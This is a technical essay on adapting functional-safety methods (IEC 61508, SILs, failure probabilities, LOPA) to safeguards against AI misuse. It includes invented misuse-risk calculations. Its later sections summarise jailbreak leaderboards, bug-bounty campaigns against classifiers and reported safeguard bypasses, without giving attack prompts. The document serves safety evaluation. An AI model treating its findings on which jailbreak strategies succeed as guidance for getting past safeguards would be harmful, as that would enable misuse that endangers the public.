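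These limits don't justify avoiding measurement when it is possible. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows them may miss a chance to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 does highly recommend statistical testing for software at SIL 4, even though another part of the standard acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

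### What IEC 61508 says about AI

Published accounts disagree about whether the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 forbids AI. Lundteigen writes that it does not permit AI. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, report that the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, but also that it "practically" forbids AI in much critical infrastructure. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, cite the standard's entry, which covers artificial intelligence for fault correction and rates it NR (not recommended) from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

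Lundteigen explains that NR means the standard strongly advises against a method, and that a developer who still uses it should justify the choice. So the entry isn't an absolute ban, and it doesn't advise against AI at SIL 1. Braband and Schäbe argue that the entry is even narrower, because the accompanying explanation describes AI that predicts or corrects faults in a control system, using rules that developers might derive directly from the specification. Such AI differs from a neural network that performs the safety function itself.

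In practice, the stricter description may be closer to the truth, because a developer would struggle to justify a neural network under the rest of the standard. Lundteigen explains that training data specify the system's behaviour only implicitly, and that reviewers can't check a trained network the way they check ordinary code. The network may also behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that railways use AI only for functions that aren't safety-critical.

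Braband and Schäbe propose treating an AI system's errors as random failures and giving them a share of the permitted failure rate. In a hypothetical example, a permitted PFD of 0.01 might be split equally between hardware and a classifier, with 0.005 for each. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the classifier would have to pass 600 representative trials without an error. Testing alone would not be enough at high SILs. They estimate that SIL 4 would require 300 million hours of failure-free operation, or about 34,000 years for a single device, so they also want assessors to analyse the model and its training data.

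### Newer guidance

Sovrano and Masetti expected a revised or replacement standard by 2024, but Lundteigen's notes still described the 2010 edition as current in July 2026. The main addition so far is a separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024. It covers AI that performs part of a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

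Developers of ordinary safety software measure code coverage, the share of the program that their tests have run. This measure doesn't apply to AI, because a network's behaviour comes from its training and not from hand-written code. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the report instead recommends more robust training, monitoring during operation, and system designs that limit the damage if the AI is wrong.

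A successor, TS 22440, is in development under the same title. ISO/IEC registered its first part, "Requirements", in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope as unchanged from the earlier report, with specific details on machine learning and some general points on security threats.

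*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, finds that AI still has no generally agreed norms for good safety practice. It concludes that developers need alternative safety arguments because AI is built using very different methods from those in conventional standards.

### Testing outside the training distribution

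An AI system can perform well on data like its training data and worse on unfamiliar data. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) suggests addressing this with a third class of SIL, alongside those for low demand and continuous operation. Testers would sort inputs by how far they depart from the training data, perhaps into five groups from "in-distribution" to "very far". They would then estimate how often each group occurs in real use and set a permitted failure rate for each.

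In an invented example with three groups, the overall failure probability is the sum of each group's share multiplied by its failure probability:

| Inputs | Share of real use | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | 90% | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Somewhat different | 9% | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Very different | 1% | 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0038 |

The very different inputs make up 1% of all inputs but cause more than half of the failures. If they made up 3% of real use and the familiar ones 88%, the overall failure rate would double to 0.0078. A test that used only familiar data would have given a failure rate of 0.001.

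Lohn tested five image-recognition networks on 1,000 photographs altered in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening and covering part of the picture, each at ten strengths. Accuracy often fell gradually as the alterations became stronger, though the pattern differed between networks and between types of alteration. This is encouraging for the proposal, because testers would struggle to set a permitted failure rate for each group if performance collapsed unpredictably.

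The networks' basic error rates were a bigger obstacle. The best image classifiers of 2020 still failed on more than 1% of familiar photographs. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second would need to be 99.999997% accurate to meet even the lowest level in aviation, which allows one failure in a thousand hours. Models have improved greatly since then, but small error rates still add up quickly when a system makes many decisions.

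The proposal also depends on knowing which unfamiliar inputs will occur and how often. Lohn largely sets deliberate attacks aside, noting that snow doesn't adapt to confuse a camera. But people trying to misuse an AI model change their methods, so last month's share of "very different" requests may be a poor guide to next month's.

### Required methods for AI safeguards

AI developers could follow IEC 61508 by requiring specific methods at each level instead of failure rates. For example, a table might list outside testing of safeguards as recommended for moderately capable models and mandatory for the most capable. Compliance would be easy to audit, and developers would have definite steps to take before failure rates can be estimated reliably.

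Developers would, however, need evidence for each step of the argument that Bishop and Redmill criticise before they could treat the levels as a substitute for failure rates. They would have to compare similar models with and without a method to measure how much it reduced successful misuse, then repeat the comparison on later models, because the method may work less well on a larger model or one with new tools. Bishop's project also suggests predicting before release how many failures remain, then comparing the prediction with what happens afterwards.

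A popular AI model receives more requests in a day than most emergency shutdown systems do in their lifetime, so developers could collect operating records much faster than the process industry. However, they would find failures harder to recognise. When a shutdown system doesn't act, the vessel is left over its pressure limit, whereas someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model has good reason not to report it. If developers count only the cases they detect, a method that makes misuse harder to notice could look as good as one that prevents it.

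Until such evidence exists, a standard could limit how much credit a developer gets for following the methods. Redmill describes a British defence standard from 1996 that did this. Even at the highest level, a developer could claim only that a function's failure was "remote", however reliable they believed the function to be. If an accident had to be "improbable", the developer needed a second function.

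## An AI misuse scenario worked through in the industrial way

Engineers can calculate how reliable a safeguard must be before they have any records of its failures, though they need those records later to show that it meets that requirement. An AI developer can therefore calculate the required reliability now. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

### From ten attempts a year to a permitted PFD

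Ten serious actors a year plan a catastrophic attack and ask an AI model for help. For each of them, there is a probability of 0.02 that the help turns a technical failure into a success. Most attacks would still fail for other reasons, such as a supplier who refuses to sell the materials or a police investigation. These obstacles leave a probability of 0.1 that the attack goes ahead. Without safeguards, the frequency of attacks due to the model would be

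10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year

or one in 50 years. Attacks that would have succeeded anyway don't count, because no safeguard on the model could prevent them.

If the developer tolerates one such attack in 10,000 years, the safeguards must reduce the frequency by a factor of 200. In general,

PFD ≤ T ÷ (N × C × M)

where T is the tolerated frequency, N the number of actors a year, C the model's contribution and M the probability that the other obstacles fail. The table repeats the calculation for a more capable model.

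| | First model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious actors a year (N) | 10 | 10 |
| Model's contribution (C) | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Probability that other obstacles fail (M) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attacks a year without safeguards | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Tolerated attacks a year (T) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Required risk reduction factor | 200 | 1,000 |
| Permitted PFD | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The first PFD is in the range for SIL 2. The second is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and a cautious engineer would specify SIL 3.

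### Two pairs of thresholds

These results become two KRI–KCI pairs once a test score stands in for C. Suppose experts judge that a model scoring 50% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting has a C of 0.02, and that one scoring 80% has a C of 0.1:

- If a model scores 50%, its safeguards may fail against at most one serious actor in 200.
- If a model scores 80%, they may fail against at most one in 1,000.

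Pairs like these are too lenient between the thresholds. A model that scores 79% has a C of almost 0.1 but only has to meet the first target, so attacks would happen almost 0.0005 times a year, which is almost five times the tolerated frequency. With a model that scores 49% and has no safeguards, attacks would happen at almost 200 times the tolerated frequency.

Each control target therefore has to be strict enough for the most capable model below the next threshold. In the example, the developer should require a PFD of 0.001 for models that score 50% or more. The target of 0.005 should start at a much lower score, where C reaches 0.0001, because any model above that point would exceed the tolerance without safeguards.

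### From a test score to a probability

Equating a score of 50% with a C of 0.02 requires a judgement separate from the arithmetic, and the available evidence suggests that this judgement is difficult.

The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. The two ratios measure different things, since the outbreak forecast covers every human cause, not just people who used a model. A developer therefore can't multiply C by five just because a test result has improved fivefold.

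Righetti (2025) attempts the whole conversion in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The model has six parameters: how many people have a given education, what share of them could make the virus, what share would be stopped, what share would try, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti estimates each from case studies, comparable events, interviews and a forecasting survey.

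The capability threshold requires a randomised trial to find that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise influenza, and an expert panel to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Righetti estimates that about 11 times as many people could then engineer a virus and avoid being stopped. The yearly probability of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The probability rises less than the number of capable people, partly because most of the additional people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

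Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the estimates and gave somewhat lower figures. In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The next table applies the invented tolerance of 0.0001 a year to the risk that AI adds in each estimate.

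| Estimate | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Added by AI | Required factor | Permitted PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.85 points | 85 | 0.012 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points | 50 | 0.02 |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk*, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 120 | 0.0083 |

The required factors differ by less than a factor of three, which is surprisingly close given that the estimates cover different events and assume different AI capabilities. But these are central estimates, and Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk with AI is 0.15% to 13%, so the permitted PFD is uncertain by nearly two SILs. The estimates also cover AI systems in general, so a single developer would need to know how much of the added risk comes from its own model.

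Forecasts are even less useful for checking whether safeguards meet such a strict target. The summary *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the experts in the larger survey thought safeguards on models, together with mandatory screening of DNA orders, would bring the risk back close to its original level. To meet the invented tolerance, the risk would have to fall to within 0.01 percentage points of the original 0.3%, and nobody can forecast rare epidemics that precisely.

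### Which input governs the result

A tenfold change in any input changes the permitted PFD tenfold. If there are 100 serious actors a year instead of ten, the permitted PFD tightens from 0.005 to 0.0005. Raising C to 0.2, raising M to 1 or lowering T to 0.00001 has the same effect. A tenfold change in any one input in the other direction relaxes the PFD to 0.05. The developer chooses T, so the uncertainty in the PFD comes mainly from whichever of the other three inputs the developer knows least about.

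Suppose N and M could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and C by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add up:

√((log 3)² + (log 10)² + (log 3)²) ≈ 1.21

The combined uncertainty is a factor of 10^1.21, or about 16. The permitted PFD could be anywhere from 0.0003 to 0.08, which covers all of SIL 2 and parts of SIL 1 and SIL 3. Knowing the exact number of actors would reduce the factor only to 13. Narrowing C to within a factor of three would reduce it to 7, so the developer should spend its research budget on narrowing C.

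N may be the most uncertain input. The cybersecurity experts in SaferAI's study disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. If so, better capability tests would not help much, and the developer would learn more from police and intelligence services.

### Industrial terms and their AI counterparts

The calculation borrows its structure from a process plant, and the match is closer for some terms than for others.

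| Industrial term | Counterpart in the example | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment under control | The model with its tools and interface, but without safeguards | Refusal training changes the model itself, so it can't be placed outside the boundary |
| Initiating event | A serious actor begins an attempt | People choose to do this, and the model may influence the choice |
| Demand | One actor's whole effort to get the model's help | The effort may include hundreds of requests |
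| Safety function | Recognising dangerous requests and withholding the help | An actor may get part of the help |
| Conditional modifier | The other obstacles (M) | The model may also help the actor overcome these |
| Proof test | Testers try to get past the safeguards | A passed test doesn't show that the safeguards are as good as new |

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "pre-mitigation assistant" for a version of the model that answers every request. A developer can define this version as the equipment under control and test it to estimate C. Refusal training then counts as a safeguard, even though it is part of the finished model.

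The number of initiating events may also depend on the model. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* distinguishes three kinds of uplift: efficacy uplift makes an attack more likely to succeed, volume uplift lets attackers launch more attacks, and target uplift gives them access to larger and better defended victims. C captures only efficacy uplift. A model that also doubled the number of attempts would halve the permitted PFD.

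The unit of demand matters even more. A PFD of 0.005 in the example means that one actor in 200 gets the help. Suppose a developer instead applies the figure to single requests, and each actor tries 100 times. If each try has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an actor gets through with probability

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

which is almost 80 times the permitted figure. For the safeguards to stop all but one actor in 200, they could fail on only about one try in 20,000.

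The other obstacles count as a conditional modifier only if they don't depend on the model. Righetti considers AI systems that help an attacker get around DNA screening or avoid the police. If such help raised M from 0.1 to 0.3, the permitted PFD would fall from 0.005 to 0.0017. When dependencies are too strong to ignore, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends replacing LOPA with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how combinations of failures lead to an accident. DNA screening is also closer to a protection layer than to a modifier, because its purpose is to prevent the harm and its operator can test it.

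The proof test is the weakest match. A test on a valve finds a fault that has developed since the last test, and a repair removes it. A jailbreak that testers discover may have worked since the model's release, and fixing it leaves any others in place. Doubling the number of tests therefore doesn't halve the PFD the way it would for a valve.

### Published attempts

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published counterpart to this calculation. For each of ten kinds of cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm without AI. The result is $67.9 billion of additional harm a year for a publicly accessible model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. To keep this below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure by a factor of 68, to about 1.5% of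 its level under public access. A limit of $500 million would require a cut by a factor of about 136, to 0.74%.

Anterola and colleagues estimated the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. The result is proportional to an outside estimate of global cybercrime, $500 billion a year (90% range $100 billion to $1 trillion). Over that range, the factor for the $1 billion limit is about 14 to 136. They also assume that AI gives defenders no benefit. If defenders used AI to prevent half of the harm from low-skill crime such as phishing, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

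A process engineer would also object to the unit of harm. About 73% of the total comes from many small crimes, but the $1 billion limit comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the limit only as a rough reference. The industrial method sets a separate tolerated frequency for each severity, so many small frauds would not count toward the frequency tolerated for a catastrophe.

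A model crosses their first capability threshold if its rate of completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company network is distinguishable from zero. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. The first two models to complete the attack, both released in April 2026, were GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten. The trigger is clear and auditable, but it doesn't determine how strong a developer's safeguards must be.

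For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too thin to support a number. They also warn that treating an obstacle as a single step can understate the risk if there are several ways around it. For example, if each of three independent routes past an obstacle has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries them all has a 27% chance of getting through.

Clymer and colleagues also calculate a yearly risk, but they measure the strength of the safeguards as time instead of a PFD. Experts estimate how many novices attempt an attack each year, how long they would persist, and how their chance of success grows with time. Testers measure how long it takes to get dangerous requests answered despite the safeguards, and the developer adds this to the time an attack would take. The added time lowers the risk because some novices give up before they succeed. This approach suits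 a classifier better than modeling it as a device that either works or fails, because people can get past most safeguards if they spend long enough. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on single values. Experts give a best guess and a range for each input, and random draws from these ranges are combined into a distribution. The distribution shows, for example, the chance that yearly damage exceeds a given amount, and a developer could base its target on a cautious value instead of the median. The predictions can also be checked against actual losses. If the method predicts ten times the usual damage and yearly losses don't rise, it needs revision.

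Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten. They argue that calculating the mean time between failures doesn't suit AI, because a model's behaviour can change and it may fail in new ways. Bands fit the industrial scheme well. If a developer could only place the unmitigated frequency between 0.01 and 0.1 a year, a tolerance of 0.0001 a year would require a risk reduction factor between 100 and 1,000, which is the range for SIL 2.

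*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that influence it. Such a network could represent a model that affects both C and M, but it requires many more estimates. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations of those influences.

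Most published results for AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, are scores. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) divides the probability of a catastrophe without controls by the probability with them, the same form as a risk reduction factor. In its simulation of a warehouse robot with corrupted sensor data, the factor is 1.527, whereas SIL 1, the lowest level, requires a factor above 10. The probability of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds is 0.506 with controls, so it would be about 0.77 without them.

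Karim and colleagues then combine this factor with others into a risk score of about 2.6 million, which has no physical unit and is meaningful only relative to other scores. *AURA* (2025) similarly gives each action of an agent a weighted score and suggests mitigations for risky ones. Such scores can help a developer choose between two controls, but they cannot be compared with a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years. Certifying a whole agent is harder still, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that researchers are producing safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine them.

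Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts and add their own comparison of the scenario-based method of Murray and colleagues with the Bayesian network approach. Several of them helped develop the methods they discuss. One of their concerns is that most current models assume no correlation between inputs, even though ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be correlated. This assumption is rarely justified. For example, a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

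A more serious problem for control targets is that estimates built from selected scenarios omit the risk from all the others. Jackson and colleagues therefore think many current methods give a lower bound on risk, while setting a threshold requires an upper bound. If the real frequency in the example were 0.1 a year instead of the estimated 0.02, safeguards that met the target of 0.005 under that estimate would allow five times as many attacks as the developer tolerates.

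Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about using several risk models to rank safeguards. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but rank the same one of three measures as reducing it most. Such a ranking helps a developer decide what to build next, but the developer needs the absolute level of risk to know whether its safeguards are sufficient.

### What carries over without failure data

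Several industrial practices would still help a developer that doesn't trust the figure of 0.005. One is to set the target before choosing the safeguards. Campos and colleagues want developers to decide how much mitigation they need before deciding how to achieve it. Otherwise, a developer that finds its safeguards fail against one actor in 50 has a strong incentive to conclude that 0.0004 attacks a year is tolerable after all. If it has already published a limit of 0.0001, outsiders can see that it has moved the limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that society should set the acceptable failure rate through public deliberation, and notes that no major jurisdiction has done so for high-risk AI.

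It also helps to make a separate claim for each safety function. "A banned user needs at least a week to get a new account" is easier to test than "the safeguards are effective." Clymer and colleagues divide their argument into specific claims, such as that the test requests represent what attackers would ask, that the testers are more competent than the novices they stand in for, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A critic can then reject one claim without disputing the whole argument.

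Feakins and colleagues think much of the work on such arguments for frontier AI focuses too much on release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer's claims should likewise cover its choice of training data and methods as well as the safeguards it adds at the end.

Developers also need no failure data to apply LOPA's rule of giving no credit to an unproven layer. Suppose a developer believes that refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring each miss one actor in ten. If they failed independently, which is far from certain, the combined PFD would be 0.001 and would meet both targets in the example. If the developer has never tested the monitoring, the developer should enter a PFD of 1 for that layer. The combined PFD is then 0.01, which does not meet even the first target.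 The developer can still use the monitoring, but has to test it before relying on it to justify a release.

Developers should also record their assumptions. In the example, the record would state who estimated that there are ten serious actors a year, what evidence they used, and who is responsible for checking the figure. Campos and colleagues propose a risk register that lists, for each risk, an owner, the level before and after mitigation, the paired thresholds and an action plan. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to document the reasoning behind every estimate, because one false assumption about how a system behaves can invalidate the whole assessment.

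Feakins and colleagues show that such a record can be useful without any numbers. In their example, a developer can't remove all information about weapons from a model's training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because some risk remains, the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including side effects such as the model flattering its users.

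Finally, a plant repeats its analysis when the equipment or the demand rate changes. An AI developer has to do this more often. Suppose the safeguards in the example have a PFD of 0.004, which meets the target of 0.005. If a new tool then doubles the model's contribution to 0.04, the permitted PFD falls to 0.0025 and the same safeguards no longer meet the target.

New jailbreaks require a similar review. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing after release and fix or restrict the model within a month if the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit. They simulated the sudden spread of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the limit because an attack takes time to prepare, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

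## Why test results for AI safeguards are not failure probabilities

In the invented misuse scenario, the safeguards were allowed to fail against at most one serious actor in 200, a PFD of 0.005. Developers and outside testers publish many figures that look comparable to a PFD, such as the share of harmful requests that got past a classifier. Engineers can turn a valve's test record into a PFD because they know what counts as one demand, later demands resemble the tests, and the valve in the plant is the one they tested. It is doubtful that any of these conditions holds for AI safeguards.

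### Requests and attackers

If 0.5% of harmful requests get past the safeguards, an attacker who makes 200 independent tries has about a 63% chance of success. But the tries may not be independent. If one attacker in 200 has a method that always works and the others have no method that works, 0.5% of requests still get through, but only 0.5% of attackers succeed, however often they try. If attackers learn from each refusal, more than 63% could succeed. A developer who knows only the rate per request therefore can't tell what share of attackers will succeed.

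The scenario counts each attacker as one demand, which still gives ten demands a year. IEC 61508 treats this as high-demand mode and limits dangerous failures per hour instead of the PFD. If each newly discovered bypass counts as one dangerous failure, two a year is about 0.00023 failures an hour (2 ÷ 8,760), more than 20 times the limit for SIL 1.

### Attackers choose the demands

Attackers look for the requests most likely to work. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI-testing non-profit FAR.AI, measured how much this matters. They collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They then tested four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five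 subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The building blocks and safeguards were the same in both columns. Expert selection alone made a combination 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. A developer who used 6.3% as a failure probability would be assuming that attackers choose combinations at random.

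The results of zero are also limited by sample size. By the 3 ÷ n rule, zero successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with up to 0.3% of all combinations working, which would be 300,000 of them. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a result of zero. Timm and colleagues present the test as a minimum standard that a model can pass without being secure.

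Test results for one category of harm don't carry over to others. The FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

The people attempting misuse can also change while the model stays the same. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out, an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. If a competitor strengthens its safeguards, some of the people it turns away will move to the next-weakest model, and they may be more persistent than that model's usual attackers.

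Attackers can also share what they find. Clymer and colleagues note that the people who find and share jailbreaks need not intend any harm themselves. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, everyone who reads about it can use it until the developer blocks it, whereas a stuck valve at one plant doesn't make valves at other plants more likely to stick. Safeguard failures therefore come in clusters, and the average failure rate before a jailbreak is published is a poor guide to the rate in the week after.

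### Safeguards change after the test

The events described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) show how quickly a test result can become outdated. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government restricted the model's export after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. By 30 June, it had trained a new classifier against the technique, and it restored access on 1 July.

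Five weeks later, Anthropic replaced another part of the safeguards. The model had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it. The number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%, and Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests. But anyone who had measured the old classifier's miss rate for harmful requests would have had to measure it again for the new one.

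Other developers also change their safeguards often. OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its protection against cyber misuse with every launch since February 2026. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. The six-hour result therefore applies to safeguards that were no longer in use.

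These changes are mostly improvements, and freezing safeguards to keep the statistics valid would do more harm than good. But after each change, a long record without failures no longer fully applies, as with repaired software. A plant can pool years of records from many similar valves, while an AI developer rarely has even three months of records from the same classifier.

### 1,736 hours of attempted jailbreaks

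*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most thorough published tests of a safeguard, conducted by Anthropic researchers on their own company's system. Developers train a constitutional classifier on artificial examples, which they generate from written rules about what to allow and what to block. In the final version, a detector that needs little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

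The company offered bounties for a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five questions that were at least half as full as an unprotected model's. They called it universal if it drew out answers to all eight.

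| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

As a PFD, the final system's rate of 0.000005 would be half the lowest target that IEC permits for an electronic safety function. Yet the person who found the vulnerability needed only about 30 hours. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total, equivalent to about 58 campaigns of 30 hours each. One success in 58 campaigns gives the safeguard a failure rate of 0.017 per campaign, more than 3,000 times the rate per attempt.

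With one failure in 58 trials, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7 ÷ 58, or 0.08. Even if the campaigns were a fair sample of what attackers do, they would support only SIL 1. To support a PFD of 0.005, the company would need about 940 such campaigns, or 28,000 hours of testing, with no more than one success. The testers didn't work in 30-hour blocks, so the division into equal campaigns is artificial, but the choice of unit matters far more than any difference between the four systems.

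The ranking of the systems is also less certain than it looks. If attempts were independent and the final system were as weak as the previous generation, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The systems protected different models, and the bounty terms and questions changed between some of the tests. Still, the results suggest that the new systems are harder to defeat, since testers found fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt in those systems and, in most tests, no universal jailbreaks.

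The best reason for caution is a finding in a footnote about the two-stage system. The system's bounty ended without a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty measured only what its participants could do under its rules. A safeguard that holds off paid testers for hundreds of hours will probably also stop many amateurs, but the test provides little evidence of how often a determined expert would succeed.

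The same applies to the large totals that developers report for newer models. SC Media reports that a public bounty on Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreaks, but they found two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. These totals measure the effort spent searching. An attacker may need far less effort, since one working method is enough.

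### How serious is a bypass?

Engineers leave harmless faults out of a PFD, so a failure probability for AI safeguards would need a rule for which bypasses count as dangerous, and it isn't obvious what that rule should be. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards, according to SecurityWeek. By the end of the month, Anthropic considered all reported jailbreaks of the model minor.

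Anthropic bases this judgement on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic places Amazon's discovery at the mild end of this range because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the one demonstration attack in the report.

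The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers only one known technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognise, so it should not be read as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01.

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets more points the further it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, the more kinds of attack it helps with, the less work it takes to use and the easier it is to obtain. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors.

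This is closer to the severity classes in a risk matrix than to a SIL. It grades how much a known bypass would help an attacker, and doesn't estimate how often attackers will find one. It could still supply the missing rule. For example, every bypass at level 2 or above could count as a dangerous failure.

A jailbreak's level depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else could would have received a serious rating, but one that finds it today would get 0. The number of serious jailbreaks could therefore fall because competing models had improved, even if the safeguards were no better. To compare years, a developer would have to re-score old cases against the same set of tools.

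### Measuring an attacker's effort instead

The most developed alternative to a failure probability is to measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards, then estimate how many attackers would make that effort. AISI reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Such a comparison can show progress even though the chance of failure is unknown. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, convert effort into risk.

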